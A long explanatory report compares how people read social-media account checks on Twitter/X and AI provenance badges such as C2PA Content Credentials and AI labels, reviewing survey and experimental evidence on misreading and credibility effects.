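# Will users read AI provenance badges correctly? Evidence from Twitter's checks and other trust marks

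## What do account checks and provenance badges certify?

Platforms, camera makers and AI image generator companies now attach small visible marks, called provenance badges, to pictures, videos and sound recordings to show where the files came from. A file's provenance is its recorded origin and editing history. The two main kinds of badge are Content Credentials marks and AI labels. A Content Credentials mark is usually an icon that opens a panel with a digitally signed history of the file. An AI label is a notice that someone made or altered the content with artificial intelligence.

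Most people have had little practice reading provenance badges. They have had years of practice with account checks, the marks beside an account name that show the account met a platform's conditions. Even so, Xiao, Wang and colleagues found in *Account Verification on Social Media* (2023) that more than half of the respondents in a US survey misunderstood the new conditions for the blue check on Twitter (now X), which the platform had changed in late 2022. Whether people will make the same mistakes with provenance badges depends partly on how similar the two marks are, and so on what each one certifies.

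### Twitter's checks since 2009

Twitter introduced the blue check in 2009, after finding that removing impostor accounts once they appeared was not enough. The original mark, the legacy check, went only to accounts that Twitter judged active, notable and authentic. "Authentic" meant that the holder had confirmed an identity. Under the rules preserved in X's *Legacy Verification policy*, applicants could do this with a photo of a government ID, an official email address, or an official website that mentioned the account. "Notable" meant belonging to a category such as government, news, entertainment or sport. Candidates for political office, for instance, could support their case with links to five news articles about themselves. Parody accounts, fan accounts and most pet accounts were ineligible.

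About 300,000 accounts held the check under this system, according to Fortune (2023). It certified both identity and a degree of public importance, so people understandably came to treat it as an award. It did not certify that the account's posts were accurate or that nobody had hijacked the account. Xiao and colleagues point out that somebody can break into a verified account, just as they can break into a website with a genuine security certificate.

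In November 2022, shortly after Elon Musk bought the company, Twitter began selling the blue check as part of a monthly subscription. Impersonators bought it immediately, including one who posed as the drug company Eli Lilly and announced that insulin was free. Musk paused the scheme after two days (GBH, 2022) and relaunched it on 12 December at $8 a month, or $11 through an iPhone. The new version included a review of each account, and subscribers who changed their name or photograph lost the check until Twitter reviewed the account again (Fortune, 2022).

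The conditions were now "complete", "active", "secure" and "non-deceptive", and none of them required account holders to prove who they were. "Secure" meant that the account was more than 90 days old (later 30) and had a confirmed phone number. "Non-deceptive" meant that Twitter saw no sign of impersonation or spam.

Gold and gray checks arrived with the relaunch, gold for businesses and gray for governments and international bodies. When Xiao and colleagues ran their survey in January 2023, they could not determine the full criteria for either colour, so the public should not be blamed too quickly for not knowing them. The rules have since become clearer. By 2024, X was telling prospective customers that a business or non-profit would receive a gold check if it bought an organisational subscription. To get a gray check, officials and public bodies must confirm their identity with documents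 or a government email address, and under the rules in X's *About grey checkmark*, officials lose it when they leave office. Gray is therefore the closest of X's current marks to the old legacy check, although it has a different colour and far fewer people can get one.

For about four months, the same blue icon marked both accounts that had proved their identity and accounts that had paid. Twitter began to wind down the legacy verification programme on 1 April 2023, and on 20 April it removed the checks of Beyoncé, Pope Francis and many less famous holders, including transit systems in San Francisco and Paris. Since then, the blue check has meant only that an account has an active X Premium subscription and meets the eligibility rules. X now states that this is not identity verification, and adds in its guide to profile labels that subscribers can verify their identity as a separate option.

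In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, partly because of the blue check. The Commission reasoned that anyone could pay for "verified" status without X meaningfully verifying who was behind the account (EU Reporter, *Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*). X has gone to court to have the decision annulled, and in September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support its case (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). X now calls blue-check holders "Premium" instead of "verified" users when it shows them to people in the European Economic Area, but the icon is the same as before. *Renting credibility* (Samyn and Rossetti, 2026), written for the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that the main problem is that X changed what the badge meant without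 changing how it looked.

### How a Content Credential works

Content Credentials follow an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body founded in 2021 with more than 300 members, including Adobe, Google and Microsoft. The standard is also called C2PA.

Suppose a news photographer takes a picture with a camera that supports C2PA. The camera's software writes a set of assertions, which are statements about the file, such as the model of the camera, the fact that the camera created the picture, and perhaps the time and place. C2PA (2025) lists 20 standard assertions and lets companies add their own, but only two are compulsory. One is the list of actions, such as "created" or "edited". The other is a "hard binding", which ties the record to this particular file with a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the file's bytes that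 changes if the bytes change.

The software then gathers the assertions into a claim and signs it with a private key, a secret number that only the signer should hold. A certificate from a recognised authority links that key to the signer. Web browsers use the same certificate technology to check secure websites. The assertions, claim and signature make up the manifest, which is stored inside the image file or in a separate store.

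If an editor then crops the picture in a program that supports the standard, the program writes and signs a new manifest that lists the original photograph as an "ingredient". This adds a step to the picture's recorded history. An AI generator also writes and signs a manifest when it creates an image, but its assertions describe the image as the work of an algorithm. It can also list the user's prompt as an ingredient.

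At the reader's end, software called a validator, often part of a website or app, recomputes the hash and compares it with the one in the manifest. It checks the signature against the certificate, then checks whether the certificate comes from an authority on C2PA's trust list. The World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* lists three possible grades: well-formed, valid and trusted. Lay readers usually see only an icon and, if they click on it, a panel with a summary.

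### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key signed the record and that nobody has altered it since. With the hash, it also shows that the record belongs to this file. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) calls such a system *declarative*, meaning that the signer declares something and the cryptography preserves the declaration exactly, whether or not it was true. C2PA likewise says that Content Credentials make no judgement on whether provenance data is true. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a study from Microsoft, which co-founded C2PA, adds that trust in the content has to rest on trust in the signer.

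*Frequently-asked questions*, a guide from the Content Authenticity Initiative, which publishes open-source software for Content Credentials, gives the example of photographing an AI-generated picture with a C2PA camera. The camera signs the photograph and records the device, the time and possibly the place, but it cannot detect that the picture is synthetic. A viewer who concludes that the scene took place will be wrong, even though every statement in the record may be correct.

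A caption on social media normally belongs to the post, not the image file, so the image's signature does not cover it. Anyone can take a properly signed photograph of one flood and present it as another.

There is also serious doubt that the signature does its limited job. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) analysed versions 2.2 to 2.4 of the specifications and found that C2PA's only security claims are that conforming validators can detect tampering with the credentials and can detect changes to the file outside an "exclusion range", a region that the signature leaves unprotected. The team judges that the present system achieves neither.

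Their evidence includes an AI image that Adam Horshack signed using a Nikon Z6 III. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025, but months later Adobe's inspection tool still reported the signature as valid. Another conforming validator reported it as invalid, and neither showed the revocation. The specifications make revocation checks optional for privacy reasons. On a Google Pixel 10 Pro, the location data was in the exclusion range. The team replaced it with a false location, which a conforming validator displayed without warning. They could also swap the trusted timestamp on a record without detection. An image from an Arizona Secretary of State pilot project validated in January 2025 but failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file.

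Some of these faults are less worrying for ordinary readers than others, since several need a deliberate attacker. The standard also offers a remedy for the expiry problem, because a trusted timestamp can keep a record valid after the signer's certificate expires if someone adds it in time. Golaszewski and colleagues credit version 2.3 and the Pixel with adopting some of their suggestions, though they found none adopted in version 2.4. But the contradictory validators make it hard to say what a user *ought* to understand, because if two approved tools disagree about one file, "the signature is valid" is a statement about both the file and the tool that checked it.

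The security of the signing device also matters. Young and colleagues argue that a conventional offline camera cannot support high-confidence results unless its maker builds in protected hardware, because the owner has physical control of the camera. Certificates can now record the security level of the signing product, but the people who design the displays will decide whether the icon reflects it.

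### One icon, several kinds of evidence

The Content Credentials icon certifies that a file has a readable history, but does not show what that history contains. A photograph and a wholly synthetic picture can carry the same icon. A viewer has to open the panel to read the assertions, which might describe the photograph as "Digital capture sampled from real life" and the synthetic picture as "Pure algorithmic media".

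AI labels have the opposite weakness, in that their message is clear but users can't see the evidence for it. A label may rest on a signed C2PA record from the generator or on a watermark, a pattern the generator adds to the pixels or sound that is too faint for people to notice but that a decoder can read. It may also come from a detector, a program that guesses from the content whether AI produced it, or repeat what the uploader declared. The label can look identical in every case, even though these sources fail in different ways. For example, an uploader can lie, and a detector can misjudge a real photograph. Young and colleagues would prefer the public to see only high-confidence results by default, with the weaker signals available to forensic investigators.

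Often there is nothing to display because the file has lost its provenance record. Social media platforms commonly resize or compress uploads, which removes the manifest or breaks its link to the file. Screenshots drop the manifest too. One engineer at an AI company told the World Privacy Forum that the stripping of metadata was the main obstacle to making C2PA systems work together. The C2PA standard provides two ways to recover a lost manifest. A watermark can carry an identifier that leads to a stored copy, or software can compute a fingerprint, a code derived from the content's appearance or sound, and search for a match. Fingerprints also match near-duplicates, so C2PA recommends that a person review the results. Both methods require a stored copy of the manifest, and in 2025 the World Privacy Forum found few repositories that held any.

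According to the Content Authenticity Initiative, viewers should conclude very little from a picture with no provenance record. It compares such a picture to a cereal box without a nutrition label, because you do not know what is inside. The technical design is less neutral. The World Privacy Forum reports that it treats a missing signature as a break in the chain of provenance and a possible sign of untrusted changes, even when the photographer just had an older camera. If the engineers attach some suspicion to a missing signature, it is understandable for lay viewers to do the same.

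### Where origin runs into identity

Provenance badges are attached to files rather than people, but they partly concern identity, as account checks do, because every Content Credential has a signer. The signer is usually a company, and readers who see its name on the panel have to decide, as they would with the name on an account, whether it is really that company and whether they trust it. Errors people make about account checks may therefore be relevant to provenance badges too.

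Content Credentials can also include a person's name. On the Verify website, where people can inspect these credentials, the "Produced by" line has shown the name on the Adobe account of whoever exported the image from Photoshop. That person need not be the photographer or own the rights. A reader could understandably take "Produced by" in its everyday sense and misread this mark of origin as identifying the image's creator.

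C2PA's designers have tried to separate a creator's identity from the rest of a file's provenance record. In January 2024, version 2.0 removed "identified humans" from the core specification, which the designers called a philosophical change. A month later, a separate Creator Assertions Working Group was formed, partly to handle identity. Under its rules, a creator can attach an identity assertion to a file through an intermediary that collects and verifies claims from elsewhere, such as a government identity document or control of a social media account. The strength of a name on a provenance badge can therefore depend on what another platform checked, and the history of the blue check shows how much that can vary. Some news organisations regard the publisher's identity as the most important signal in the record.

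### Four kinds of error

Users can read a badge correctly without understanding hashes. For a blue check today, they need to know only that the account holder pays for a subscription and has passed some basic checks, none of which establish identity. For a Content Credentials icon, they need to know that a signer has attached a history to the file, that the panel shows that history, and that the signer could be wrong. An AI label means that a person or system had grounds for reporting the use of AI.

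Users can fail to read badges correctly in four ways. *Ignorance* is when the user does not know what the badge means and says so. *Misreading* is when the user has a false belief about what the badge certifies. *Overextension* is when the user knows roughly what it certifies but infers more. *Inference from absence* is when the user draws a conclusion from the lack of a badge.

| Error | Blue check | Provenance badge |
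|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | A new user of X sees the check and admits to having no idea what it is for. | A newspaper reader notices the icon on a photograph and cannot say what it means. |
| Misreading | A user in 2026 believes that X has seen the account holder's passport. | A viewer believes that the Content Credentials icon marks pictures taken with a camera. |
| Overextension | A user in 2021 knows that Twitter has confirmed a senator's identity, and concludes that the senator's figures are correct. | A viewer knows that the record names a camera and a date, and concludes that the caption is accurate. |
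| Inference from absence | A passenger decides that a transit agency's account is fake because it has no check. | A viewer decides that a picture is real because it has no AI label. |

Whether someone reads a badge correctly depends on its current rules. A person who believed in 2021 that the holder of a blue check had confirmed an identity with Twitter was right, but would be misreading the check if they still believed it in 2026.

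Ignorance and misreading are also hard to separate in a survey. If a questionnaire has no "I don't know" option, some people who don't know what an icon means will appear to hold a false belief about it. The difference probably matters, because people who know they don't understand an icon have a reason to look it up or ignore it, while people who feel sure of the wrong meaning don't.

Misreading and overextension can produce the same answer. A respondent who calls a signed photograph "trustworthy" may think the badge certifies that the image is true, or may know that it records a camera and a date and draw a bad inference from that. To tell the two apart, researchers have to ask separately what respondents think the badge means and what they conclude from it. A better explanation of the badge could correct a misreading, but it would tell nothing new to someone who already knows what the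 badge records.

Inference from absence is peculiar in that it is sometimes sound. How much a missing AI label should change a viewer's mind follows from a standard rule of probability:

odds of AI after seeing no label = odds before × (share of AI pictures without a label ÷ share of camera pictures without a label)

In a hypothetical feed, half of the pictures are AI-generated, 30 per cent of those still carry a label when they reach the viewer, and no camera photograph is labelled by mistake. An unlabelled picture then has about a 41 per cent chance of being AI-generated, not much lower than the 50 per cent before the viewer checked for a label. If labels survived on 95 per cent of the AI pictures, the chance would drop to about 5 per cent, and the viewer could reasonably infer that an unlabelled picture was not AI-generated. The viewer makes the same inference in both feeds, and nothing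 on the unlabelled picture shows which feed it is in.

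## How widely were Twitter's blue, gold and gray checks misread?

In January 2023, about two months after Twitter first sold the blue check, Xiao and colleagues asked 299 American adults what an account needed to get one. While 57 per cent correctly said a paid subscription, 52 per cent wrongly said that Twitter still had to confirm who ran the account. Few people held false beliefs about the gold and gray checks, because few had any idea what they meant.

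### The blue check in January 2023

The team used Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, to recruit a sample that matched the US population by age, gender and race. One question listed nine possible requirements for a verified account, and respondents ticked all they thought applied, for social media in general and for three platforms. The table covers two of the nine requirements and gives the share of respondents who ticked each.

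| | The platform confirms identity | The account has a paid subscription |
|---|---|---|
| Social media in general | 87% | 8% |
| Facebook | 75% | 9% |
| TikTok | 65% | 11% |
| Twitter | 52% | 57% |

Facebook is a baseline because it still confirmed identities that month and did not charge. A quarter of respondents left the identity box empty even for Facebook, so some of the 48 per cent who left it empty for Twitter probably did not know what any platform required, let alone that Twitter had changed its rules. Compared with Facebook, the identity figure for Twitter was 23 points lower and the payment figure was almost 50 points higher. By that measure, about twice as many respondents knew that Twitter was selling checks as knew that it had stopped asking for ID.

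A user can know that a badge is for sale and still misread it. At least 25 of the 299 respondents must have ticked both payment and identity, since 170 ticked payment and 154 ticked identity. It was reasonable to guess that a paid badge might also involve an identity check. A month later Meta, Facebook's parent company, announced a subscription that charges for a check and also asks for government ID.

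The team described Twitter's new conditions to respondents without naming Twitter, and 56 per cent judged them insufficient for verification, while 33 per cent judged them sufficient. Of the 168 people who explained what was lacking, 110 said that the process did not confirm who the account holder was. These people already had a clear idea of what verification ought to involve, so any false belief they held about Twitter's check probably came from not having heard that the rule had changed.

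### How solid is the 52 per cent?

People who got the rule wrong had a good excuse, because legacy checks were still on display and looked the same on a post as paid ones. Among the accounts Xiao and colleagues tracked, about 46 per cent of those with a blue check that January had held one since before the change. These accounts also tended to have more followers, so users probably saw them more often. Someone who took a blue check to mean a confirmed identity would often have been right about the account, but wrong about what Twitter now required of new applicants.

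The researchers tried to separate the rule from the typical account by asking both what platforms required of verified accounts and what those accounts were usually like. Respondents generally gave identical answers to both questions, and the researchers dropped the second set of answers. Some of the 154 people who ticked identity for Twitter may therefore have been describing the accounts they usually saw. If so, 52 per cent overstates how many people were wrong about the rule.

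The sample, by contrast, may understate how confused the wider public was, because people who find and complete paid online surveys tend to have better digital skills than average.

The questionnaire also included an attention check, which told respondents to disregard the prompt and pick a particular answer, and 263 of the 299 got it wrong. After reading their written answers, the team decided that they had been paying attention and that the question was at fault. This is plausible, since people who click at random seldom write sensible comments. Those who passed and those who failed also gave similar ratings to Twitter's conditions (a negligible difference of 0.09 standard deviations). But only 36 people passed, and the comparison covered their opinion of those conditions, not their beliefs about what the checks meant. The survey is still worth using, but it needed a second one to back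 it up.

### Gold and gray: mostly ignorance

Xiao and colleagues write in their abstract that over 80 per cent of respondents "misunderstand" the gold and gray checks, but their detailed figures give a different impression.

| Answer | Gold | Gray |
|---|---|---|
| Did not know | 239 (80%) | 259 (87%) |
| Correct meaning | 26 (9%) | 15 (5%) |
| Anything else (by subtraction) | 34 (11%) | 25 (8%) |

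Nearly everyone in the "over 80 per cent" told the researchers that they did not know what the checks meant, so "misunderstand" wrongly suggests that most people had the wrong idea. At most 11 per cent of respondents gave a wrong meaning for gold and 8 per cent for gray. A critic of Twitter could still fairly say that 91 per cent failed to give the right meaning for gold and 95 per cent for gray, which is worse than the headline figure.

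The paper reports about 24 leftover answers for each colour, which fits gray but is 10 short for gold. Those 10 people may have left the question blank or written something unusable, but the paper does not explain the gap.

A minority of respondents thought they knew what the gold and gray checks meant. About 60 people gave an answer other than "don't know" for gold, and 26 of them (43 per cent) were right. With the paper's smaller count for gold, the figure would be 26 out of 50 (52 per cent). For gray, 15 out of 40 (38 per cent) were right. With so few people, the margins of error are about 13 points either way for gold and 15 for gray, so the survey cannot show whether people who thought they knew were more likely to be right or wrong.

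Most wrong answers took one of two forms. Some people thought gold or gray marked accounts that Twitter had verified under its old free system, and others thought the colours were tiers of paid subscription. Xiao and colleagues point out that the first error gives people a reason to trust the account and the second a reason to distrust it.

Both guesses were understandable. Of the gold-check accounts the team tracked, 87 per cent had previously held a legacy check, so people who linked the two had mistaken a real pattern for the rule. Twitter began selling gold checks to organisations in March 2023, so respondents who called gold a paid mark were wrong in January but would have been roughly right two months later.

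The gold and gray checks were also only weeks old, and Twitter was assigning them inconsistently under unclear criteria. On 30 January 2023, some New York Times accounts had gold checks and others had blue ones, for no reason the researchers could find.

Their pilot studies suggest that a word beside the icon may have helped people understand it. In December 2022, Twitter's gray check carried the label "Official", and the 15 people in the first pilot trusted it more than the blue check. The label was gone by the second pilot in January, when all 25 respondents said they did not know what the gray check meant and all but one said the same of gold. Both groups were tiny, and the team gave the first a list of criteria to choose from but asked the second what the marks meant, so the label may not fully explain the difference.

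The survey therefore measured two different failures. Twitter had changed the meaning of the blue check, which people already recognised, and many still gave it the old meaning. The gold and gray checks were new, and most people said they didn't know what they meant.

### A second survey, with Facebook for comparison

*I can say I’m John Travolta . . . but I’m not John Travolta* (Powers, Gravel and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger survey, of 1,600 US adults, also recruited through Prolific. The survey ran in 2023, after Facebook began charging for checks and before Musk renamed Twitter X.

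They first reviewed the verification rules of eight platforms between April 2022 and August 2023. From February 2023, a program checked each platform's policy page daily for changes, and the team used the Internet Archive to recover earlier ones. At the start, all eight reserved checks for notable accounts, verified those accounts with identity documents and charged nothing, although YouTube asked for documents only when it thought they were necessary.

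Twitter then abandoned all three of these rules. Facebook and Instagram also opened their checks to everyone for a fee, but kept the ID requirement. LinkedIn opened its check without charging, and confirmed identities through an ID service or an employer. The other four kept their main rules. Twitter was the only one of the eight to drop the identity requirement, so a person who used several platforms had good reason to keep expecting a check to confirm identity.

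Powers and colleagues randomly assigned each respondent a Twitter or Facebook version of their survey. They showed respondents two contradictory posts, one of them from an account with a check, and asked which was more likely to be correct. Then they asked what requirements an account had to meet to get the check. Respondents answered in their own words, and the researchers sorted each answer into one or more categories.

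| What respondents wrote | Twitter | Facebook |
|---|---|---|
| The platform confirms the holder's identity | 25.1% | 54.2% |
| The account holder pays | 56.0% | 10.4% |
| The platform checks for a real person, for example by phone or email | 18.4% | 18.3% |
| Only notable accounts qualify | 10.8% | 19.3% |
| Anyone can qualify | 8.9% | 1.4% |
| The account is a reliable source | 2.7% | 3.7% |
| Don't know | 7.6% | 17.2% |

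Everyone answered the same question about either Twitter or Facebook, assigned at random. People asked about Twitter were half as likely to mention identity and five times as likely to mention payment as those asked about Facebook, which is good evidence that people had noticed a difference between the platforms.

They were much less aware that Facebook had changed its rules too. In January, when Facebook's check was still free, 9 per cent of the respondents to Xiao and colleagues wrongly ticked payment for it. In the later survey, after Facebook had started charging, 10 per cent correctly mentioned payment. Powers and colleagues put the low awareness down to Facebook's policy being new and getting little coverage, whereas journalists had followed Twitter's changes closely.

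The figures may slightly understate how well Facebook users understood the checks. When explaining the real policies at the end of the study, the researchers told participants that Facebook had a separate process for public figures and notable brands alongside the new subscription. Someone who wrote that checks were for notable accounts had therefore described one of the two ways to get one.

People who answered "don't know" may be no safer than those who misread the check, because people can knowingly rely on a badge they don't understand if they assume that somebody competent is behind it. One Facebook respondent admitted to not knowing the qualifications for a check and added, "I kind of blindly trust it has been adequately verified." Neither survey shows how common this is.

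### Did people learn between the two surveys?

In one survey, 52 per cent of people thought Twitter confirmed identities, compared with 25 per cent in another survey months later. Powers and colleagues suggest that understanding may have improved, but they warn that the surveys are not directly comparable, so the difference is not good evidence of improvement.

The 52 per cent figure comes from a checklist, and the 25 per cent figure from an open-ended question. A checklist reminds people of beliefs they would not have thought to write down. People answering an open-ended question write what comes to mind first, so leaving something out does not mean they would deny it.

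Xiao and colleagues used both methods for a similar question. When they asked respondents to write what a "verified" badge meant in general, 61 per cent mentioned identity. When the same respondents saw the list, 87 per cent ticked identity as a general requirement. The share rose by 26 points even though respondents had learned nothing new about Twitter between the two questions.

There are two simple ways to apply that gap to the Twitter figures:

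- If removing the list costs the same number of points, 52 per cent becomes 52 − 26 = 26 per cent (25 without rounding). That is what Powers and colleagues found, so there may have been no improvement at all.
- If removing the list costs the same proportion of answers, 52 per cent becomes 52 × (61 ÷ 87), or about 36 per cent. There would then have been a real fall of about 11 points.

Neither calculation is reliable, because the two teams asked different open questions and sorted the answers differently. Xiao and colleagues asked what a badge means and counted "not a bot" as an answer about identity. Powers and colleagues asked what an account must do to get a badge and put such answers in a separate category for real people. If Xiao and colleagues had used those categories, their 61 per cent would have been lower and the effect of the list larger, which would leave even less room for improvement.

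Still, at least some people probably learned what the checks meant from months of news coverage, and the removal of the legacy checks in April 2023 took away one source of confusion. Powers and colleagues do not give exact dates for their survey, so it is unclear how many respondents had seen those checks disappear. Understanding most likely improved modestly, but nobody can now determine by how much. The 25 per cent is also best read as a minimum, since some people who believed that Twitter confirmed identities will have written only about the $8 fee.

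A third survey used another format. For NewsGuard's *Most Americans Put Misplaced Trust in X's Blue-Check Verification System* (2023), YouGov polled 1,147 US adults in October 2023, six months after the legacy checks had gone. NewsGuard sells reliability ratings of news sites. The main finding was that 60 per cent of X users did not know that the blue check essentially meant the account holder had paid for it. That figure is based on 670 X users, according to MediaPost's *Study Finds Most X Users Don't Know Blue Verification Marks Are Paid*.

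That 60 per cent again includes both people who misread the check and people who didn't know what it meant. About four in ten respondents chose a wrong meaning, with a quarter saying the account was authentic and 16 per cent choosing higher credibility. The remaining 19 points or so chose "none of these" or "don't know".

YouGov also allowed only one answer, so anybody who thought that X both charged for the check and confirmed identities would count as informed or misinformed depending on which they picked. The question format also affects how many people mention credibility. On YouGov's list, 16 per cent chose that answer, but only 2.7 per cent of the Twitter group wrote anything like it for Powers and colleagues.

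These surveys are fairly strong evidence that in 2023 at least a quarter of American users thought the blue check confirmed identity or authenticity. The share could have been closer to half, particularly at the start of the year.

### Were older or less technical people more likely to be wrong?

Xiao and colleagues suggest in their abstract that older age and lower digital literacy may make people slightly more likely to misunderstand Twitter's verification, but their data barely support this.

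Respondents rated their understanding of ten technical terms as a measure of digital literacy. The correlation between their total score and the belief that Twitter confirmed identities was −0.028, where 0 means no relationship. For age it was 0.030. Neither correlation is statistically significant, and each accounts for less than a tenth of one per cent of the variation in people's answers. The link with age disappeared in an analysis that considered several factors together.

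The share of people who thought that Twitter confirmed identities did not rise or fall steadily with literacy score either. It was 48 per cent in the lowest-scoring quarter, 65 per cent in the next, and 46 and 47 per cent in the top two. If technical knowledge protected people from this mistake, the lowest-scoring quarter should have made it most often, but the second-lowest did.

The skill measure was weak because respondents rated their own knowledge of ten terms. One term, "Proxypod", was made up, yet a quarter of those aged 18 to 27 claimed some understanding of it, compared with 12 per cent of those aged 58 and over. Younger people may therefore have inflated their scores more than older people did. The survey found no effect of age or skill, but with 299 respondents it could have missed a small one.

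The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) still quoted the claim, along with the main finding on the blue check, despite X's objection that the sample was small, American and taken too close to the launch.

The lack of a clear pattern in the errors is not very reassuring for badge designers. If most of the errors had come from people with poor technical skills, teaching those people might have solved much of the problem, but nearly half of the most confident quarter got the blue check wrong. Knowing technical terms evidently does not help much when someone has not heard that a company changed its rules.

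### Since 2023

The YouGov poll appears to be the latest survey that asked people directly what X's check means. Nobody seems to have run an equivalent in 2025 or 2026, or to have repeated the questions about gold and gray. In January 2023, 80 per cent of people did not know what gold meant and 87 per cent did not know what gray meant, but the three colours have been in use for almost four years, so those figures are a poor guide to how many people don't know today. During the Commission's investigation, X said that it had done no research on how users perceived the blue check.

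X has dropped the word "verified" in Europe but kept the icon, so a survey comparing European users with users elsewhere could show how much the word contributed to the misreading. The survey would have to account for the fact that some Europeans may have learned what the check means from publicity about the fine, regardless of the new wording.

The closest recent study is *User ID verification* (2025), an experiment by Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, on whether a blue tick changes how people respond to posts. Fewer than half of the participants noticed the tick, and Ofcom did not test what they thought it meant. The American researchers had pointed the check out or asked about it by name, so their figures describe what people believe about a badge when they are thinking about it. Many of the same people may not notice the badge while scrolling through a feed.

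## Did the checks change what people believed, and who exploited them?

Misreading a badge and being swayed by it don't always go together. In the survey by Powers and colleagues, people described Twitter's and Facebook's checks quite differently, yet both checks influenced their judgements equally. Experiments on whether checks make posts more believable have produced conflicting results. A check seems to have little effect when people judge a single post from a stranger, and more when they have to choose between two accounts or have just had the badge explained to them.

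### One post at a time

Vaidya, Votipka and colleagues (2019), in *Does Being Verified Make You More Credible?*, tested the legacy check in two online experiments, with 748 Americans in 2017 and 2,041 in 2018. The first found no effect, so they ran the larger one to make sure they had not missed one. The figures below are from the larger experiment unless stated otherwise.

Each participant saw one invented tweet from an invented account, such as a restaurant review by "The Food Critic" or a warning about bacteria in soda fountains. A third of participants saw Twitter's check beside the account name, a third saw the words "Verified account", and a third saw neither. The researchers measured belief indirectly, by asking whether the tweet made people more or less likely to do something, such as eat at the restaurant. They reasoned that people must find a claim credible before they act on it.

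Of those who saw the check, 53.1 per cent said they were more likely to act as the tweet suggested, compared with 51.2 per cent of those who saw no mark. After adjusting for the tweet's content, the team estimated that the check multiplied the odds of a more favourable answer by 1.07 (the odds ratio, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.88 to 1.31). Starting from 51 per cent, that interval covers roughly anything from a fall to 48 per cent to a rise to 58 per cent. The check may have done nothing, and a rise of a few points is also possible, but the results count against anything much bigger. The team had planned to detect a "small" effect of 0.2 standard deviations, which corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.44, above the top of the interval.

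Participants mostly judged the claim itself. When they explained their answers, 70.7 per cent cited the tweet's content and only 1.4 per cent mentioned the check or its absence. Adding "MD" to the name of an account that warned about coffee made no difference either, so participants may have been ignoring most clues about the author, not just the check.

Later, the researchers showed participants two versions of the tweet and asked which one they had seen. While 57.1 per cent chose correctly with at least some confidence, only 33.4 per cent of all participants were both correct and sure. Some of the others were probably guessing, since a guess between two images is right half the time. Participants remembered the words "Verified account" more often (63 per cent) than the icon (53 per cent). But noticing the mark made no detectable difference to their willingness to act.

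Participants also defined the check in their own words before and after reading Twitter's one-sentence definition, which said the badge showed that an account "of public interest is authentic". The share who correctly mentioned identity rose from 74.3 to 83.5 per cent. The share who thought verified accounts were more trustworthy sources rose from 5.9 to 6.9 per cent. That increase could be chance, but in the 2017 experiment the share rose from 5.8 to 9.4 per cent, which was statistically significant. The definition therefore helped people who did not know what the check meant, but did not correct those who read too much into it. The word "authentic" may be part of the reason, because it can describe a claim as well as a person.

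Neely and Witkowski (2024), in *Social Media Authentication and Users’ Assessments of Health Information*, ran a similar test in August 2023, when the check was already for sale. They showed 534 Florida adults with social media accounts two real posts by doctors on X. One was about how well COVID-19 vaccines work, and the other was about a study that the doctor said disproved the claim that measles vaccines cause autism. For each post, a random half of the participants saw the original and the rest saw a copy without the check.

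| | With check | Without check |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 post: confident that it is accurate | 58.3% | 55.2% |
| COVID-19 post: likely to repost or like it | 30.1% | 26.9% |
| COVID-19 post: likely to follow the doctor | 20.3% | 17.5% |
| Measles post: confident that it is accurate | 59.9% | 54.7% |
| Measles post: likely to repost or like it | 28.1% | 30.3% |
| Measles post: likely to follow the doctor | 23.6% | 20.2% |

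The one statistically significant result was puzzling. With the check, more people said they were "very likely" to repost or like the measles post (11.9 against 6.7 per cent), but fewer said "somewhat likely", and the combined share was slightly lower. Neely and Witkowski reasonably treat this result as unimportant.

The sample was too small to rule out a useful effect on belief. The five-point difference in confidence for the measles post has a margin of error of about eight points. Trust in public health officials had a far stronger influence. People who trusted them "a lot" had 14 times the odds of calling the COVID-19 post accurate as people who did not trust them at all, and 21 times the odds for the measles post. Many participants had probably made up their minds about vaccines long before they saw either doctor's account.

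By August 2023 there was also a good reason to ignore the check, since it showed only that the doctor was a subscriber who had met some basic conditions. Neely and Witkowski did not ask participants whether they had noticed the check or what they thought it meant, so we don't know how many ignored it for that reason.

### When two accounts disagree

Powers and colleagues showed each survey participant one of two pairs of contradictory posts. In one pair, two accounts claimed to be the same police department, and one reported a bomb threat that the other called false. In the other, two doctors disagreed about whether coffee was linked to an invented disease. The researchers randomly chose which account in each pair had the check and did not mention the check to participants.

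Of the participants, 43.9 per cent thought the post from the account with the check was more likely to be correct, 24.1 per cent chose the other post, and 32.1 per cent said that either could be right. The paper describes these answers as evenly distributed, and its statistical tests were for other things, such as differences between platforms. But the researchers placed the check at random, so the two posts should have received equal support if nobody was using it. The gap was 20 points, with a margin of error of about four, which is strong evidence that the check influenced people. Even so, 52 per cent of participants said it had no effect on their choice.

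Nearly equal shares favoured the account with the check on Twitter (43.8 per cent) and Facebook (44.0 per cent). More than half of the Twitter group later mentioned payment when explaining how accounts got a check. On average, then, knowing that Twitter's check was for sale does not seem to have made people discount it.

Powers and colleagues treat "either" as the correct answer, because verified accounts can post falsehoods. That seems too strict for the police posts. If two accounts claim to be the same police department and a platform has confirmed the identity of one, that account is more likely to be genuine and its warning deserves more weight. This inference was sound under Facebook's rules, though not under Twitter's. Participants favoured the check more for the police than for the doctors (odds ratio 1.56), which suggests that some were reasoning this way. Younger people relied on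 the check most. Of those under 30, 52 per cent chose the account with the check, compared with 24 per cent of those over 70, who were more inclined to say that either post could be right.

The researchers then asked participants to define the check, gave each an invented verification policy, and showed them the posts again. Each policy combined one option from each of three pairs.

| Policy | Favoured the account with the check |
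|---|---|
| Only well-known people and organisations can apply | 80.8% |
| Anyone can apply | 69.3% |
| Applicants must show government ID | 78.0% |
| Applicants must confirm a phone number or email address | 72.0% |
| The check is free | 76.8% |
| Account holders pay a monthly fee | 73.2% |

People responded sensibly to the ID requirement, although its effect was modest. They gave slightly more weight to fame than to ID, though fame is a worse guide to whether a post is true. Requiring payment made no significant difference to which post they believed, but fewer people found a paid policy acceptable (43 per cent) than a free one (64 per cent).

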